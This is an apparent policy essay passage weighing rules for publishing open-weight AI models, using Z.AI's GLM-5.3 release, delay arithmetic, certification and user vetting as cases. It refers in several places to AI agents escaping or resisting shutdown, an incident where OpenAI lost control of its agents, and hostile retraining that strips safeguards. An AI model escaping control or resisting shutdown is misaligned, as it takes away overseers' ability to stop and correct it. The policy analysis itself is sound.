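Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the model is too dangerous to publish, and that publishing it in that case would do 1,000 times as much harm as the delay. The delay is then worthwhile if *s* is above 5 per cent. That threshold is low, but a developer can fall below it by testing badly or by deciding to publish the model regardless of the results.

Z.AI gave an approximate release date before the extra tests were finished, and none of the assessments described above appeared in time to influence it. In its case, *s* was probably small. The tests seem to have been meant more to improve the safeguards than to decide whether to release the weights.

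The formula leaves out what other people can do with advance notice. Security partners had eleven days to use GLM-5.3 before attackers could download it, and everyone else had a public warning, which Brockman repeated on 17 August. This was useful but left little time to fix anything. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, which began in April, let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. After a flaw is found, somebody has to write the repair and thousands of organisations have to install it.

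If Z.AI had given its model to CAISI and Anthropic and waited five more weeks to publish the weights, both assessments could have come out first. But Z.AI might reasonably have hesitated to give its best unpublished model to a competitor and to the government that had put it on a trade blacklist. Irregular tested the version that Z.AI had already released.

### Can outsiders understand a model they can't have?

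A rule that requires understanding a model before publishing its weights could prevent the research that produces that understanding, because people learned much of what they know about open models from published weights. This is the most serious objection to the rule. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders with the weights can attack a model with the same tools real attackers would use, which testing through a company's service doesn't allow. Published weights also let other scientists repeat the work.

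A developer could let researchers fine-tune a model and study its internal activity on the developer's premises, without letting them take a copy of the weights away. This would answer most of the scientific objection while keeping the model closed. However, research would be slower, far fewer people could take part, and critics would depend on the company they were criticising. Sending copies to approved researchers would be easier for everyone, but LLaMA leaked after it was shared that way.

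### Who decides, and how often they would be wrong

The proposal requires someone to decide when a model is well understood. Toh and Jain consider leaving this to developers, which is quick but unchecked, or to thresholds set in law, which are authoritative but slow and crude. They prefer an independent body that would certify models, with a shared international standard for what counts as evidence. At present each company decides for itself. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, after minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish.

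An independent judge would also make mistakes. Suppose 100 capable models come up for review and five are too dangerous to publish. A judge who recognises 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the others would let one dangerous model through and block four dangerous models and nine or ten harmless ones. About 70 per cent of the blocked models would be harmless, so developers who objected to a block would often be right.

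The judge can later approve a harmless model it wrongly rejected, but it can't recall a dangerous one it wrongly approved. This supports a strict standard when the possible harm is very large, but not a vague one. Japan's institute got two very different scores for the same model within weeks. A developer whose release depended on such a score would need to see exactly how the testers reached it and be able to challenge it.

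### The case against precaution

An August 2025 article in AI Frontiers took the opposite view, arguing that powerful open models should be legal by default and that governments should restrict them only if the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. On this view, regulators should consider how confident they are in their estimates of a harm's size and likelihood, as well as the estimates themselves. Experts disagree widely about loss of control, so *d* and *H* in the formula above would be guesses, while *B* is a loss that people would notice.

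The essay also objects to treating the model as the only place to stop harm. Banks can block a payment, and laboratories that make DNA can refuse an order, whichever model the customer used. If every leading model stays closed, everyone who needs one will have to rent it from a handful of companies, which the essay calls "digital feudalism".

The essay's premise that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage has not lasted. A year after the essay, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and anyone could download a model that wrote working attacks. The essay's point about confidence is stronger for loss of control, where no test has shown an open model that people couldn't stop. But waiting for confident evidence is risky because nobody can recall published weights.

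AI Frontiers would accept a requirement for outside testing before release, with the results shared with government institutes and the decision explained in writing. Özcan and colleagues want much the same tests. But when the tests are inconclusive, as they often will be, AI Frontiers would let the developer publish, while Özcan and colleagues would have it wait.

### Incumbents, defectors and the laboratories themselves

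The two rules also place unequal demands on developers. A company can sell a closed model that nobody understands well, while a challenger that depends on open weights must prove that its model is well understood. The leading closed developers would keep their income while the challenger worked on that proof, and they employ many of the experts whom whoever assesses it would consult. One remedy is to restrict poorly understood closed models too, for example by limiting their autonomy until they pass the same tests. Toh and Jain go some way towards this by proposing a capability limit above which nobody should build or deploy a system, open or closed.

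A single developer that ignores the second rule can undo much of what the others achieve by following it. Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. They should, but preparation takes time, and slower releases provide some. The objection shows that we should not expect the rule to keep a dangerous ability private for ever, but it does not settle whether an extra six months would be worth having.

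The first rule assumes that laboratories can control the models they keep, but in July OpenAI could not. Publishing the weights would have made that incident worse, so the incident isn't an argument for openness. It does suggest that the second rule comes too late. A developer that doesn't understand a model well enough to publish it may not understand it well enough to run thousands of agents on it either. The hostile retraining and sealed-network tests described above would be just as useful before a laboratory first uses a model internally on a large scale.

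### Waiting a fixed time

A simpler rule would let developers publish any model that is a set number of months behind the best closed ones. Nobody would have to decide whether the model was well understood. Defenders would know how long they had to prepare, and could use the closed models in the meantime.

A six-month wait would change very little. In July, without any such rule, AISI found open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. A rule would have an effect only if it required a longer wait than the market already produces. A twelve-month wait would have kept GLM-5.3 closed until early 2027.

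The lag is also hard to measure. Baptista and Chen report Z.AI's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at finding flaws and Mythos 5 scored 83.8, so there was no lag in that skill. GLM-5.3 was far behind at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent to Mythos 5's 78.0. A cautious regulator would use the skill with the shortest lag, while developers would ask for an average across skills.

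The choice of rule would have made a large difference to GLM-5.3:

| Rule | Could Z.AI have published GLM-5.3 in August 2026? |
|---|---|
| Delay for about two weeks and test with partners | Yes |
| Stay six months behind closed models at hacking overall | Yes, but only just |
| Stay twelve months behind | No, not until early 2027 |
| Show that the safeguards survive hostile retraining | Almost certainly not |
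| Show that a hostile derivative would add little to existing dangers | Unclear without making and testing one |
| Keep the weights closed and give vetted users access | No |

A fixed wait also doesn't account for differences in how quickly abilities become harmless. Companies can repair much of their software in a year, which can make a model's hacking ability less dangerous. But a model that could keep itself running despite everyone's efforts to stop it would be no safer to publish after a year unless people had found a way to stop it by then.

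### Vetting the users

Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict their strongest hacking models to organisations that register with them. This lets the companies keep every means of control they have after release. The restrictions have no end date, whereas Z.AI's lasted eleven days. They also shut out anyone the company rejects or hasn't yet approved. Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would read attack logs immediately, and an open one was available.

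Vetting customers guards against misuse better than it guards against loss of control. A company that checks its customers is mostly looking for criminals and hostile governments, but the operator of a runaway agent may be honest. OpenAI itself would have passed almost any background check in July. To reduce the risk of accidents, the provider would have to check that customers keep logs, watch their agents and can switch them off quickly.

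Developers could combine these approaches. A developer might first give a new model to vetted users, including outside researchers who can retrain it on the developer's premises. After a year, the developer could publish the weights if a derivative trained to escape was still easy to stop. Otherwise, it could keep them closed and test again as defences improved. Most models would probably pass, since most are far from capable enough to escape. But their users would have to wait a year, and a challenger that builds its reputation by publishing early might not survive the delay.
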